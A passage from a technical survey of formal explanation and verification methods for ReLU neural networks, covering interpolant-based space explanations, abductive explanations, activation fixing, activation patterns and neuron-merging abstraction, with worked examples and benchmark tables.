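Here all three inequalities give 0.6, so the network is safe as long as each input stays less than 0.6 away from 0.5. The variant with a factor of 0.5 gives half that distance. For these two variants, one can usually derive a conventional robustness guarantee from the interpolant with a little arithmetic.

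A user who needs a particular box to be safe can put the box into A instead of the point. The query is then an ordinary robustness query, which may fail. If it succeeds, the interpolant extends the guarantee beyond the box.

The idea of explaining a network's decisions with interpolants is a few years older. McMillan adapted interpolants to statistical inference in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020). In that paper, A is an input, B is the network's prediction, and the shared vocabulary is usually the activations of a hidden layer. The resulting explanations are statistical, while a space explanation holds for every input in its region.

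### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

The tool of Labbaf and colleagues, SpEXplAIn, is built on OpenSMT and offers three strategies.

*Generalize* computes an interpolant as above, using any of the five variants from decomposed to decomposed dual. It can start from an existing explanation instead of a single input, and the new region always contains the old one.

*Reduce* removes unnecessary inequalities from an explanation. When an explanation consists of inequalities joined by "and", a subset of them may be enough to contradict B. The solver can return such a subset, called an unsatisfiable core. Dropping the other inequalities makes the formula shorter and the region at least as large. The quick version uses the core the solver returns. The exhaustive version keeps removing inequalities until every remaining one is needed for the contradiction, which takes many more solver calls.

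*Capture* frees only a few chosen features. A contains the values of those features, and B contains the network and the values of all the other features. Those other features are private to B, so the interpolant can't contain them. For one patient in a medical dataset, the result might give combinations of age and blood pressure that are guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged only if the patient's other features stay the same.

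### Sizes and times on three networks

Labbaf and colleagues tested the strategies on three trained ReLU networks:

- a heart-attack model with 13 medical indicators as inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and two classes (high and low risk), tested on 303 patients
- an obesity model with 15 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons, and seven classes, tested on 50 people
- a model for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs, one hidden layer of 200 neurons, and ten classes, tested on 50 images.

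Each combination of model and settings had a total time limit of two hours. The table gives averages for Generalize. Each cell lists the share of features that the explanation "relaxes" (no longer fixes to a single value), the number of inequalities, and the time per input.

| Variant | Heart attack | Obesity | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| decomposed | 0%; 20.1; 0.03 s | 0%; 29.0; 0.30 s | 0%; 927.3; 9.17 s |
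| Farkas | 97%; 51.0; 0.04 s | 72%; 45.8; 0.30 s | 100%; 209.0; 10.12 s |
| factor 0.5 | 100%; 51.0; 0.04 s | 100%; 45.8; 0.34 s | 100%; 209.0; 10.25 s |
| dual | 100%; 51.0; 0.04 s | 100%; 46.1; 0.30 s | 100%; 209.0; 10.42 s |
| decomposed dual | 100%; 198.2; 0.04 s | 100%; 64.1; 0.42 s | 100%; 67,330.6; 10.55 s |

The choice of variant barely affects the time, which suggests that the solver spends most of it finding the proof. The decomposed variant is useless at this cut because it just repeats the input's values.

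The sizes of the three middle variants equal the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes: 50 + 1 = 51 for the heart-attack model, 200 + 9 = 209 for the MNIST model, and 40 + 6 = 46 for the obesity model. The proof seems to use one inequality to establish each neuron's on/off state and one more to rule out each rival class. If so, the dual region for a network with one hidden layer contains exactly the inputs for which every neuron keeps its state and the network still predicts class c. The region would end wherever any neuron switches, even if the predicted class stays the same.

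The decomposed dual covers the largest region, but its lists of alternatives make it very long. On MNIST it averages 67,330 inequalities, or about 320 alternatives for each of the 209.

On the heart-attack model, the quick version of Reduce shortened the dual explanations from 51 inequalities to 38.8 in about half a second. The exhaustive version shortened them to 6.4 in 8 seconds, and the Farkas explanations to 3.8 in 17 seconds. So for a typical patient, about 45 of the 51 inequalities in the dual explanation were not needed to guarantee the class. This fits the guess about neuron states, since most neurons can switch without changing the prediction.

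The exhaustive version of Reduce ran out of time on both larger models, obesity and MNIST. The quick version removed only a few inequalities on the obesity model, and on MNIST it finished only for the decomposed variant, where it removed none. The two-hour limit allows an average of 144 seconds for each of the 50 images, compared with 10 seconds for computing the interpolant. Reduce has to solve a harder query than Generalize because a region usually doesn't determine the state of every neuron, as a single input does, so the solver has to split cases again.

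Capture makes the reduction easier. With the quick version, it took 47 seconds per image on MNIST, where reducing a full explanation had timed out. On the heart-attack model, with all features fixed except the chosen pair, exhaustive reduction left 9.4 inequalities after Capture and 17.4 after Generalize. For age and blood pressure, the region from Capture was larger in 84% of cases, and in the other 16% neither region contained the other.

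### Freeing one feature at a time

Most earlier methods with guarantees look for a subset of features that is enough to fix the class. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2026) puts these methods and space explanations into one framework based on abduction, the search for a condition that would account for an observation. Let T describe the network and the permitted inputs, and let O be the observation that the class is c. An explanation is any condition φ on the inputs that is compatible with T and, together with T, implies O. The methods differ in the form they allow φ to take.

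Their example is a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons,

n1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)
n2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3),

which chooses class 1 if n1 ≥ 4·n2 and class 2 otherwise. Working this out by hand, class 1 wins exactly when 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2. For the input (1, 1, 3), which belongs to class 1, three kinds of explanation cover very different shares of the input space:

| Kind | Condition | Share of input space |
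|---|---|---|
| abductive | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| interval | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 | 19% |
| unrestricted | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% |
| all of class 1 | 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2 | 91% |

An *abductive explanation* fixes some features to their original values and leaves the others free. (The name is established, though it covers only a special case of abduction.) In the example, x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantee class 1 for any x2. Neither is enough alone. For instance, with x3 = 3, x1 = 0 and x2 = 4, the two sides of the class condition are 15 and 16, so the input is in class 2. An *interval explanation* gives each feature a range, so its region is always a box. Only the unrestricted condition can express that a high enough x3 compensates for a low x1.

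The standard way to compute an abductive explanation is to go through the features in some order, free each one, and use a verifier to check whether the class can now change. If it can, the feature goes back to its fixed value. This takes one query per feature. Widening the fixed values into intervals takes more queries, and the features that come first tend to get the widest intervals.

On the heart-attack model, Labbaf and colleagues compared both kinds with dual interpolants:

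| Method | Features relaxed | Inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Generalize | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The gap in solver calls is a real advantage, but all the times are so short that the differences between them matter little on this model. The only existing program for interval explanations handled decision trees, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version for networks and limited how often it tried to widen an interval. A different limit would change the results in the interval row. The interpolants are also five to six times as long as the other explanations.

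Generalize can also start from these simpler explanations. It took 0.39 seconds from an abductive explanation and 2.53 seconds from an interval one, so the query gets slower as the starting region grows. Interpolants computed from interval explanations were always strictly larger than the starting boxes.

Using a single query saves more time when the input has many features. Labbaf and colleagues rescaled the MNIST images to sizes from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels and ran SpEXplAIn against VeriX, a tool for abductive explanations. VeriX slowed down steeply as the number of pixels grew, while the time for Generalize stayed fairly stable. Adding layers had the opposite effect, and beyond four hidden layers this version of the method never finishes, according to *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*.

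Abductive methods have been applied to much larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) computes explanations for a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs by reusing work from one query in the next. An MNIST image took about 74 minutes on average, and the guarantee holds only for changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Of the 784 pixels, about 327 could vary within this limit without changing the class. For another 207, the verifier found a change that altered the class, and for the remaining 249 it ran out of time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to choose an order of features, and reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX's successor on medium-sized to large networks. Nobody has computed a proof-based interpolant for a network with close to 230,000 ReLUs.

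### How large the regions are

"100% relaxed" means only that no feature is fixed at one exact value. A feature that can move by just a millionth of its range still counts as relaxed. But an abductive explanation relaxes a feature only by freeing it over its entire range. The 38% and the 100% in the table above therefore measure different things, so comparing them can't show that interpolants generalise more.

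Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (2026), measured volume instead. They drew random points from the heart-attack model's input space and counted how many satisfied each explanation. They also measured area in two-dimensional slices, where two features vary and the other eleven stay at the patient's values.

| Variant | Features relaxed | Share of full volume | Share of area in slices |
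|---|---|---|---|
| Farkas | 97% | 0.00077% | 0% |
| factor 0.5 | 100% | 0.034% | 34% |
| dual | 100% | 0.35% | 49% |

The dual regions are about 450 times as large as the Farkas regions, but the count of relaxed features barely reflects this difference. The 0% for Farkas slices is expected if all the boundaries pass through the patient's data point, because about fifty half-planes whose edges meet at one point in a two-dimensional slice usually share only that point.

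Conversely, volume can make a wide region look small. A 13-dimensional cube that fills 0.35% of the input space spans 65% of every feature's range. On MNIST, a region that spanned 65% of every pixel's range would fill only about 10⁻¹⁴⁷ of the input space, so random sampling would almost certainly never hit it. Volume also gives the same weight to every combination of values, including combinations that no patient has.

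Pictures of a region can also mislead. Labbaf and colleagues often show projections onto two features. A pair of values belongs to the projection if *some* setting of the other eleven features puts the point inside the region. For the decomposed dual, the projections they show fill the whole plane, although the region does not fill the whole space. Slices avoid this exaggeration, but they show the region only for fixed values of the other features.

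The most rigorous way to compare two regions is to have a solver check whether one contains the other. When Labbaf and colleagues compared interpolants with interval explanations this way, consistently neither contained the other. The same was often true of two different interpolants, such as an exhaustively reduced Farkas explanation and an unreduced dual one. Their claim that interpolants are more general than earlier explanations therefore holds where they enlarged an earlier explanation. For interpolants computed directly from an input, the claim relies on relaxed features and projections, both of which make the method look better than it is.

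### Making the formulas readable

A region described by 51 inequalities in 13 variables is hard for a doctor to use, so Leopardi and colleagues extract simpler objects from such regions. They work with the Farkas, factor-based and dual variants, whose regions are convex. Every object they extract lies inside the region, so the guarantee still covers it.

One such object is the region's longest line segment. They pick random pairs of points on the surface and keep the pair that is farthest apart. In a slice for age and cholesterol, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the result was

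0.3 ≤ age ≤ 1 and cholesterol = −0.096 · age + 0.24.

The prediction stays the same all along this line. Leopardi and colleagues interpret such a segment as a linear relation between the two features. This is risky because the longest segment of a rectangular region is a diagonal, which would look like a relation even if the limits on age and cholesterol were separate. The researchers discarded four of their eight examples because the regions were nearly round, so the direction of the longest segment meant little, but a rectangle would pass this test.

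For images, they compute the point of the region closest to zero. Since 0 is black, this is roughly the darkest image for which the explanation still guarantees a classification of, say, 6. The pixels that stay bright are the ones the explanation depends on. Finding this image is a standard optimisation problem and takes a few seconds, even for formulas that are megabytes in size.

Farkas explanations gave dense, clear digits, while dual explanations gave sparse, fuzzy ones. Leopardi and colleagues conclude that Farkas, the stronger variant, suits images better, and Kolárik and colleagues agree. But the Farkas region from a given proof lies inside the larger dual region, so its darkest image can't be darker than the dual region's and will tend to look more like the original. A clear picture may only mean that the explanation has generalised less. The fuzzy digits could be more useful to someone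 checking the network, because they show how little of a 6 is enough for the network to classify it as a 6.

Even a readable explanation describes only the network's behaviour, which may not match reality. The heart-attack model is right about 85% of the time, so some explanations guarantee a wrong prediction across a whole region. One relation that Labbaf and colleagues found with Capture links high risk to increasing age and *decreasing* blood pressure. They present it as resembling a real-world phenomenon, but doctors normally treat high blood pressure as the risk factor. The proof shows that the network behaves this way for patients like the one in question, which might lead a cardiologist to distrust the network.

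## Fixing neuron activations to reach deeper networks

Interpolating from a single input takes only one solver query, but the query gets much harder as the network gets deeper. Labbaf and colleagues encode every ReLU with its "or", so the solver has to split cases layer after layer. Most of this work is unnecessary, because running the network on the input immediately shows which neurons are on. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) pass this information to the solver. They can *fix* a neuron, which removes its "or" from the formula, or *guide* it, which tells the solver which alternative to try first.

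### Fixing

Each neuron is either on or off at the input s being explained, and this state is called its phase. The method fixes a neuron by keeping only the half of its formula that applies at s, so a neuron fixed on always returns its weighted sum, and one fixed off always returns 0. The simplified network agrees with the real one as long as the fixed neurons stay in these phases. The solver produces an interpolant for the simplified network, and the method then adds the fixed neurons' phases to the interpolant as extra conditions.

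The two-neuron network is safe for all inputs between 0 and 1, so we widen both ranges to run from 0 to 2. Outputs of 1.2 or more are still unsafe. At s = (0.8, 0.4), the two weighted sums are 0.2 and 0.4, so both neurons are on and the simplified network is

y = (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 − 1.

An unsafe output now requires x1 ≥ 1.1. The Farkas interpolant is x1 ≤ 0.8 and its dual is x1 < 1.1. With the phases added, the dual region is

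x1 < 1.1, x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2.

The last two conditions are essential. The input (1, 2) satisfies x1 < 1.1, and the simplified network outputs 1, which is safe. In the real network, the second neuron is off for this input, the first returns 2, and the output is 2.

Kolárik and colleagues prove that the method is sound whichever neurons it fixes:

**Theorem.** *Suppose that s satisfies a condition φ′, and that φ′ guarantees class c in the simplified network. Let φ_C state that every fixed neuron has the same phase as at s. Then "φ′ and φ_C" guarantees class c in the real network, and s satisfies it.*

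The last part holds because φ_C comes from the phases at s. For the rest, take any input that satisfies both conditions. Every fixed neuron in the first layer is in the phase to which the simplified network fixes it, so both networks compute the same values there. The same then holds for the second layer, and so on up to the output. Since φ′ guarantees that the simplified network predicts c, the real network predicts c too.

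The published proof wrongly treats the formula for the simplified network as equivalent to the conjunction of the real network's formula and φ_C. The two differ at the input (1, 2), where φ_C is false but the simplified network has an output. The theorem still holds, because the proof only needs the conjunction to imply the simplified network's formula, and it does.

If a neuron is close to switching at s, fixing it puts a boundary of the region right next to s. The method can avoid this by leaving a neuron unfixed when its weighted sum is within, say, 0.001 of zero.

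Finding the largest region that the method can return requires a solver only when some neurons remain free. When every neuron is fixed, substituting the weights layer by layer turns every neuron's sum and every class score into a linear function of the inputs. The region is then defined by one phase condition per neuron and one inequality per rival class. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) already stated this as a proposition. In the example, the substitution gives exactly the three inequalities of the dual region, and no interpolant from the fully fixed network can extend beyond that region.

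### Guiding

Guiding doesn't restrict the region, unlike fixing, which limits it to inputs with the same phases as s. An SMT solver repeatedly picks an undecided statement and guesses whether it is true. General-purpose solvers pick without regard to the network's layers. Kolárik and colleagues give the solver an ordered list of suggestions, one for each neuron's phase at s, starting with the first layer.

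For each suggestion γ, the method adds a new true/false variable g and the rule "if g, then γ". Whenever the solver has to guess, it sets the first undecided g to true. Once every g is decided, it returns to its usual heuristics. The solver can always satisfy a rule by setting its g to false, so the rules never change whether the formula has a solution.

The order matters because a neuron's phase depends on the layers before it. Once the solver has fixed the phases in those layers, it can rule out the neuron's wrong phase with a single linear check. In the best case, a network with 700 neurons needs about 700 such checks. A solver that starts by guessing phases in the last layers may have to try a huge number of combinations before it finds a contradiction.

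MathSAT 5 already accepted suggestions of this kind, but only for statements that occur in the formula. Z3 and OpenSMT now accept arbitrary ones.

### Leaving some neurons free

The *hybrid* method fixes most neurons and leaves free those that seem to matter for the decision. It first uses projected gradient descent to look for an adversarial example, an input close to s that the network puts in another class. Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most weakens the current class, while keeping it within a small distance of s. The hybrid method then leaves free the neurons whose phases differ between the two inputs and fixes the rest. It also guides the solver.

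In the two-neuron network, the first neuron is off and the second is on at the input s = (0.4, 0.2). Increasing x1 and decreasing x2 from s leads to the unsafe input (1.1, 0), where both neurons are on. The hybrid method therefore fixes only the second neuron. The largest region it can return is x2 < x1 < 1.1, which has more than twice the area of the largest region with both neurons fixed.

If a free neuron feeds into a fixed one, the fixed neuron's phase condition is no longer a single linear inequality in the inputs. The final region may then have a more complicated shape than the convex region obtained by fixing every neuron.

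### Results up to 14 layers

Kolárik and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer on five datasets and explained 100 random inputs from each. On the medical data, they stopped at eight layers because training deeper networks often failed.

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Layers | Time limit per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 3,072 | 43 | 1–14 | 15 min |
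| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 10 | 1–14 | 10 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 10 | 1–14 | 10 min |
| heart attack | 13 | 2 | 1–8 | 5 min |
| obesity | 15 | 7 | 1–8 | 5 min |

The direct encoding of 2025 produced no explanations for networks with more than four layers, and it reached four layers on the heart-attack networks. Guiding alone scaled much better, even though it keeps every "or" in the formula. This suggests that much of the direct encoding's difficulty came from the order in which the solver made its guesses.

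Fixing every neuron was the fastest method on the medical data and the traffic signs, but it timed out on the deeper MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. Kolárik and colleagues attribute the timeouts to OpenSMT's simplex component, which came close to its worst-case running time on these heavily constrained problems. The number of inputs can't be the only reason, since the traffic signs have as many as CIFAR10. Substituting the weights would give the largest region with a few matrix multiplications, so the timeouts don't mean that the task is hard. The hybrid method avoided the problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

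The choice of interpolation variant made little difference to how the methods scaled, except in the hybrid method with the decomposed dual, which produced many non-convex constraints. The decomposed variant was the fastest, but it usually returned only the original input, so most comparisons use Farkas interpolants.

With 200 neurons per layer, the queries were much harder, and only some methods finished on every network size. Fixing every neuron still scaled very well on the traffic signs.

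### Comparison with VeriX

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), a tool for abductive explanations, frees one feature at a time and lets each free feature change by at most ε from its original value. It processes the features in order of sensitivity, starting with those that affect the class score least. On MNIST with ε at 5%, this order left an average of 181 pixels fixed, compared with 294 for a random order, and took about 175 seconds per image.

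VeriX can also use an incomplete verifier. When the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation remains sound but gets longer. With an incomplete verifier and a random feature order, VeriX took 100 seconds per image and left 467 of the 784 pixels fixed.

Kolárik and colleagues ran VeriX with the complete check in order of sensitivity and with the incomplete check in random order. They set ε to 0.5%, 5% and 100%, where 100% lets a free feature take any value in its range. VeriX was much slower than the new methods on the image datasets, where it has to process hundreds or thousands of features. On the heart-attack data, which has 13 features, it was slightly faster than all the new methods. On the wider networks, with 200 neurons per layer, it failed on most of the image tasks but did well on the medical ones.

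VeriX's explanations take up a few kilobytes, while those of Kolárik and colleagues can reach tens or hundreds of megabytes.

VeriX is no longer the fastest tool of its kind. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes its successor, VeriX+, which cuts the running time on MNIST by 90%, but Kolárik and colleagues could not get VeriX+ to run on their benchmarks. The comparison also omits De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's method, which was up to 16 times faster than a reimplementation of VeriX on small networks. Their largest network has seven layers and about 230,000 ReLUs, whereas a network with 14 layers of 50 neurons has only 700 ReLUs.

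Kolárik and colleagues say that their approach can explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. The claim is fair for explanations that can relate features to each other and apply across the whole input space, but too strong for explanations that list fixed pixels and allow limited changes to the other pixels.

### Whether fixing shrinks the regions

Fixing adds a condition for every fixed neuron, so one would expect it to produce smaller regions. Kolárik and colleagues tested this with Farkas interpolants on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, by checking which regions contain which others.

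| Region from | Lies within the region from | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| guiding | fixing every neuron | 100% |
| guiding | hybrid | 95% |
| hybrid | fixing every neuron | 98% |

Guiding and the direct encoding gave equivalent regions in 98% of cases. Fixing every neuron therefore almost always produced a region at least as large as the others. Kolárik and colleagues suggest this is because the inputs that share all of s's phases still cover a large area, and because simpler, convex constraints are easier for interpolation to generalise.

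The two-neuron network suggests a more specific reason. With s = (0.8, 0.4) and the direct encoding again, suppose the proof first establishes each neuron's phase and then rules out an unsafe output. The sizes of the 2025 explanations suggested proofs of this kind. The first neuron is off only if x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which the proof rules out using x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 from A. The second is off only if x1 ≤ x2, which the proof rules out using x1 − x2 ≥ 0.4 from A. To rule out an unsafe output, it uses x1 ≤ 0.8, also from A. Only s satisfies all three inequalities.

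With both neurons fixed, the Farkas region is a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). It is larger than the region from the direct encoding because the phase conditions x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 put its boundaries where the neurons switch, while the direct encoding puts them through s. This would also explain why the hybrid regions are smaller than the fully fixed ones, since each free neuron again adds a boundary through s.

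With the dual variant, the direct encoding also puts the boundaries where the neurons switch, and both methods return the same region. The advantage of fixing activations in these checks may therefore come largely from the choice of Farkas interpolants. With looser variants, Kolárik and colleagues often found that neither region contained the other. The direct Farkas regions are also so small that they are easy to exceed.

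On MNIST, Kolárik and colleagues compared the darkest images that the explanations allow for three digits. Fixing every neuron allowed darker images than guiding did, again with Farkas interpolants. VeriX's explanations allowed only a few isolated pixels to turn black, even with ε at 100%.

These comparisons don't show how much of the network's full class each region covers. In the two-neuron example, even the dual region with both neurons fixed covers only about a fifth of the safe inputs. Gopinath and colleagues found the same limitation in an aircraft network with six layers of 50 neurons. They proved 3,600 regions, each defined by the phases of all neurons in the first five layers. Together, the regions covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 per region. They warn that a region defined by all the phases at one input may contain little besides that input.

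A possible remedy is to drop phase conditions that the guarantee doesn't need. Gopinath and colleagues start with the phases of all neurons fixed and free whole layers, beginning with the last, until the predicted class can change. They then free individual neurons in that layer. This takes at most one solver call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that patterns with far fewer neurons can enlarge the verifiable region by several orders of magnitude.

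### Invariants across layers

Kolárik and colleagues also tried fixing in a method without interpolation, one that treats the network like a program with a loop. Each pass through the loop computes one layer, and the program's state consists of the current layer's values and its number. The method looks for an *inductive invariant*, a statement about the state that meets three conditions:

1. It holds for the input s.
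2. If it holds at one layer, it holds at the next.
3. If it holds at the output, the network chooses class c.

The part of the invariant that concerns the inputs then serves as the explanation. For the two-neuron network and s = (0.8, 0.4), one invariant is

- at the input: x1 ≤ 0.9 and 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5
- at the hidden layer: h1 ≤ 0.4 and h2 ≤ 0.6
- at the output: y ≤ 1.

Each line implies the next, and the last one excludes unsafe outputs. A sequence of interpolants between layers has the same property, but here the solver finds the statements by filling in templates. A typical template is "at layer _, neuron i is at most _". The solver guesses values for the blanks and keeps the statements that pass the first two checks. If the remaining statements together imply class c, they form the explanation. Templates give the user more control over the shape of the region, but the solver can only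 find invariants that fit them.

On the medical data, the search mostly timed out with the ordinary formula for a layer. Using the phases from s in the formula made the search much faster and solved cases that had timed out. On the image datasets, the prototype timed out every time because it is sensitive to the number of inputs.

### Activation patterns as interpolants

Activation patterns can also help prove a property for a whole set of inputs. Gopinath and colleagues look for a pattern σ of on and off neurons at one layer. They first prove that every input in the set produces σ, which involves only the layers up to that one. They then prove that every input that produces σ leads to a safe output. A pattern that works for one property can also help prove others with the same safe outputs.

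Gopinath and colleagues describe these patterns as interpolants. Strictly, a pattern is a Craig interpolant only if the second step can be proved from the later layers alone. They define that step for inputs to the whole network, so its proof may also use facts about the earlier layers. Either way, the two steps together prove the property.

To find σ, they run the network on many inputs, record the phases at a layer, and train a decision tree to predict the output class from those phases. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, which the verifier Reluplex then checks. This is close to sampling-based interpolation, with the candidates limited to lists of on and off neurons.

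On the aircraft network, they tried this for three properties. Each requires the advice "clear of conflict" for a certain set of inputs, and the same pattern at layer 5 looked most promising for all three. For the first property, the pattern covered all 195 recorded inputs in the set, but the second step failed until they extended the pattern to 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The two steps then took seven minutes in total, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof.

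For the other two properties, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the recorded inputs, so the two-step proof did not apply. Gopinath and colleagues instead divided each input set into many parts, mostly according to the phases in the first five layers, and checked the parts in parallel. For one property, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours, while the longest parallel job took just over two hours. For the other, which concerns the slow, distant intruder from the 2017 tests, the direct proof took five hours and the longest parallel job took an hour and a half. These times don't show how much computation the method saved, because many jobs ran at once. Only the first of the three results is evidence for using a pattern as an interpolant.

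*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) treats an activation pattern as a certificate for a class, since the network provably assigns that class to every input that matches the pattern. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the 2019 method into a tool that also learns thresholds, such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02". The tool's proofs cover only inputs and layer values within the ranges found in the matching training examples.

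On an MNIST network, Prophecy found a pattern of on and off neurons that matched 917 training images of the digit 2. The verifier Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three, taking 20 minutes in total. Prophecy can also learn rules from much larger models, but without proving them. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, it learned a rule for identifying images that CLIP classifies correctly. The rule was right on every training image it matched, but on only 67% of the new images it matched.

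## Merging neurons by weights or by behaviour

Fixing a neuron removes a case split but doesn't make the network any smaller. Another way to simplify a safety query is to merge neurons and verify the smaller network that results. Some methods choose which neurons to merge by comparing their weights, and others by comparing their values on sample inputs. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, call comparison by weights syntactic and comparison by values semantic. (For interpolants, the same two words distinguish proofs from samples.)

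### Merging without lowering the output

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, assume that the network has a single output y and that values above some threshold are unsafe. A few extra neurons can bring other properties into this form. For the unsafe condition "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3", for example, they add ReLU(y2 − y1) and ReLU(y2 − y3), whose sum is positive exactly when the condition holds. They then aim to build a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, so that if the smaller network stays below the threshold, the original does too.

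Suppose that raising the value of either of two neurons in the same layer never lowers y. The method merges them into one neuron and gives each incoming connection the larger of the two original weights, so the new neuron's value is at least as large as either original value. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights. The merge therefore has the same effect as raising both neurons to the new value, which cannot lower y. For two neurons that lower y when their values rise, the method uses the smaller incoming weight instead, because reducing their values raises y.

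A neuron can also raise y along one path and lower it along another. The method splits such a neuron into copies that keep its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights between them. Elboher and colleagues sort the copies by whether they raise or lower y and by the sign of their outgoing weights, so one neuron may become four. Splitting therefore enlarges the network before merging shrinks it. Once the method has merged everything it can, each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

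In the two-neuron network, both neurons raise y. Their weights on x1 are 1 and 1, their weights on x2 are 1 and −1, and their constants are −1 and 0. Taking the larger number each time, and adding the outgoing weights, gives

y ≤ 2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

With both inputs between 0 and 1, the right-hand side can reach 4. Outputs of 1.2 or more are unsafe, so the proof fails even though the original network's output never exceeds 1.

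Choosing better incoming weights would not be enough. Any single neuron whose value is never below h1 or h2 must reach 1 at the input (1, 1), where h1 = 1, and at (1, 0), where h2 = 1. Its outgoing weight of 2 then allows y = 2, which is still unsafe. The property holds because h1 and h2 are never large together, which the interpolant h1 + h2 ≤ 1 can express but a merged neuron can't.

The rule for weights also requires the values entering the layer to be non-negative, since a larger weight on a negative value gives a smaller product. This always holds after the first hidden layer, because ReLUs never output negative numbers, but a network's inputs can be negative. If x2 could be −1 in the two-neuron network, the input (1, −1) would give y = 2, while the merged network would return 0. Elboher and colleagues mention the condition in an example but state their general result for every input.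 Measuring each input from its lower bound and adjusting the constants to match would satisfy the condition.

### Splitting again

When the verifier finds an unsafe output in the merged network, the method runs the original network on the same input. The merged two-neuron network returns 4 at (1, 1), where the original returns 1, so this counterexample is spurious. Following the CEGAR loop, the method then takes a neuron out of its group, recomputes the weights and verifies again. Here the group has only two neurons, so the first split restores the original network, and merging has only made verification take longer.

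In a larger network, Elboher and colleagues choose which neuron to separate by scoring each incoming connection. The score is the amount by which merging changed the connection's weight, multiplied by the amount by which it changed the neuron's value on the counterexample. They separate the neuron with the highest score from its group. In one of their examples, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The highest scores are 3·3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2·2 = 4 for the third, so they separate the first.

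Splitting a merged neuron never raises the network's output or lowers it below the original network's, so the smaller network remains an over-approximation. If every proof attempt fails, the loop ends with the original network, apart from the neurons copied at the start, so the method is complete whenever the verifier is complete.

### Results on the aircraft networks

Elboher and colleagues ran the complete verifier Marabou on the 45 aircraft networks with and without merging. Each network has 300 ReLUs, or up to 1,200 after the initial copying. On 90 queries with a limit of 20 hours each, merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. Among the queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

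The networks on which these proofs succeeded were larger on average than the originals (385 neurons compared with 310, including inputs and outputs). Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

They also tried 900 robustness queries, around inputs where the network clearly preferred one manoeuvre to the next best. Merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks averaged only 104 neurons. But it also reduced the number of queries solved from 893 to 805. One would expect both results if crude abstractions work when the safety margin is wide, while a narrow margin forces many rounds of splitting that take longer than a direct proof.

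### Fewer copies and frozen neurons

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) noticed that neurons only need to have the same effect on y to be merged, whatever the sign of their outgoing weights. Each neuron therefore needs at most two copies instead of four.

They also added a second way to remove a neuron, called freezing. It replaces a neuron that raises y with that neuron's upper bound, and a neuron that lowers y with its lower bound. The next layer absorbs the resulting constant. In the two-neuron network, freezing h1 at 1 gives y ≤ 1 + h2, which can reach 2. That is much better than 4 but still unsafe. At each step, the method picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value and either merges or freezes it, whichever should lose less precision.

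Undoing these steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original, because a merge uses weights that earlier merges in neighbouring layers may have changed. Liu and colleagues keep a graph of which steps depend on which, and undo a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

They tested the method on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and on a CIFAR10 classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. The table shows the number of robustness queries solved and the average time, with a limit of 10 hours per query.

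| Network | Perturbation | Marabou alone | Marabou with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits (25 queries) | 0.02 | 25; 60 s | 25; 100 s |
| digits (25 queries) | 0.05 | 7; 28,465 s | 20; 8,057 s |
| CIFAR10 (12 queries) | 0.001 | 12; 8,824 s | 12; 1,582 s |
| CIFAR10 (12 queries) | 0.004 | 0; 36,000 s | 7; 15,201 s |

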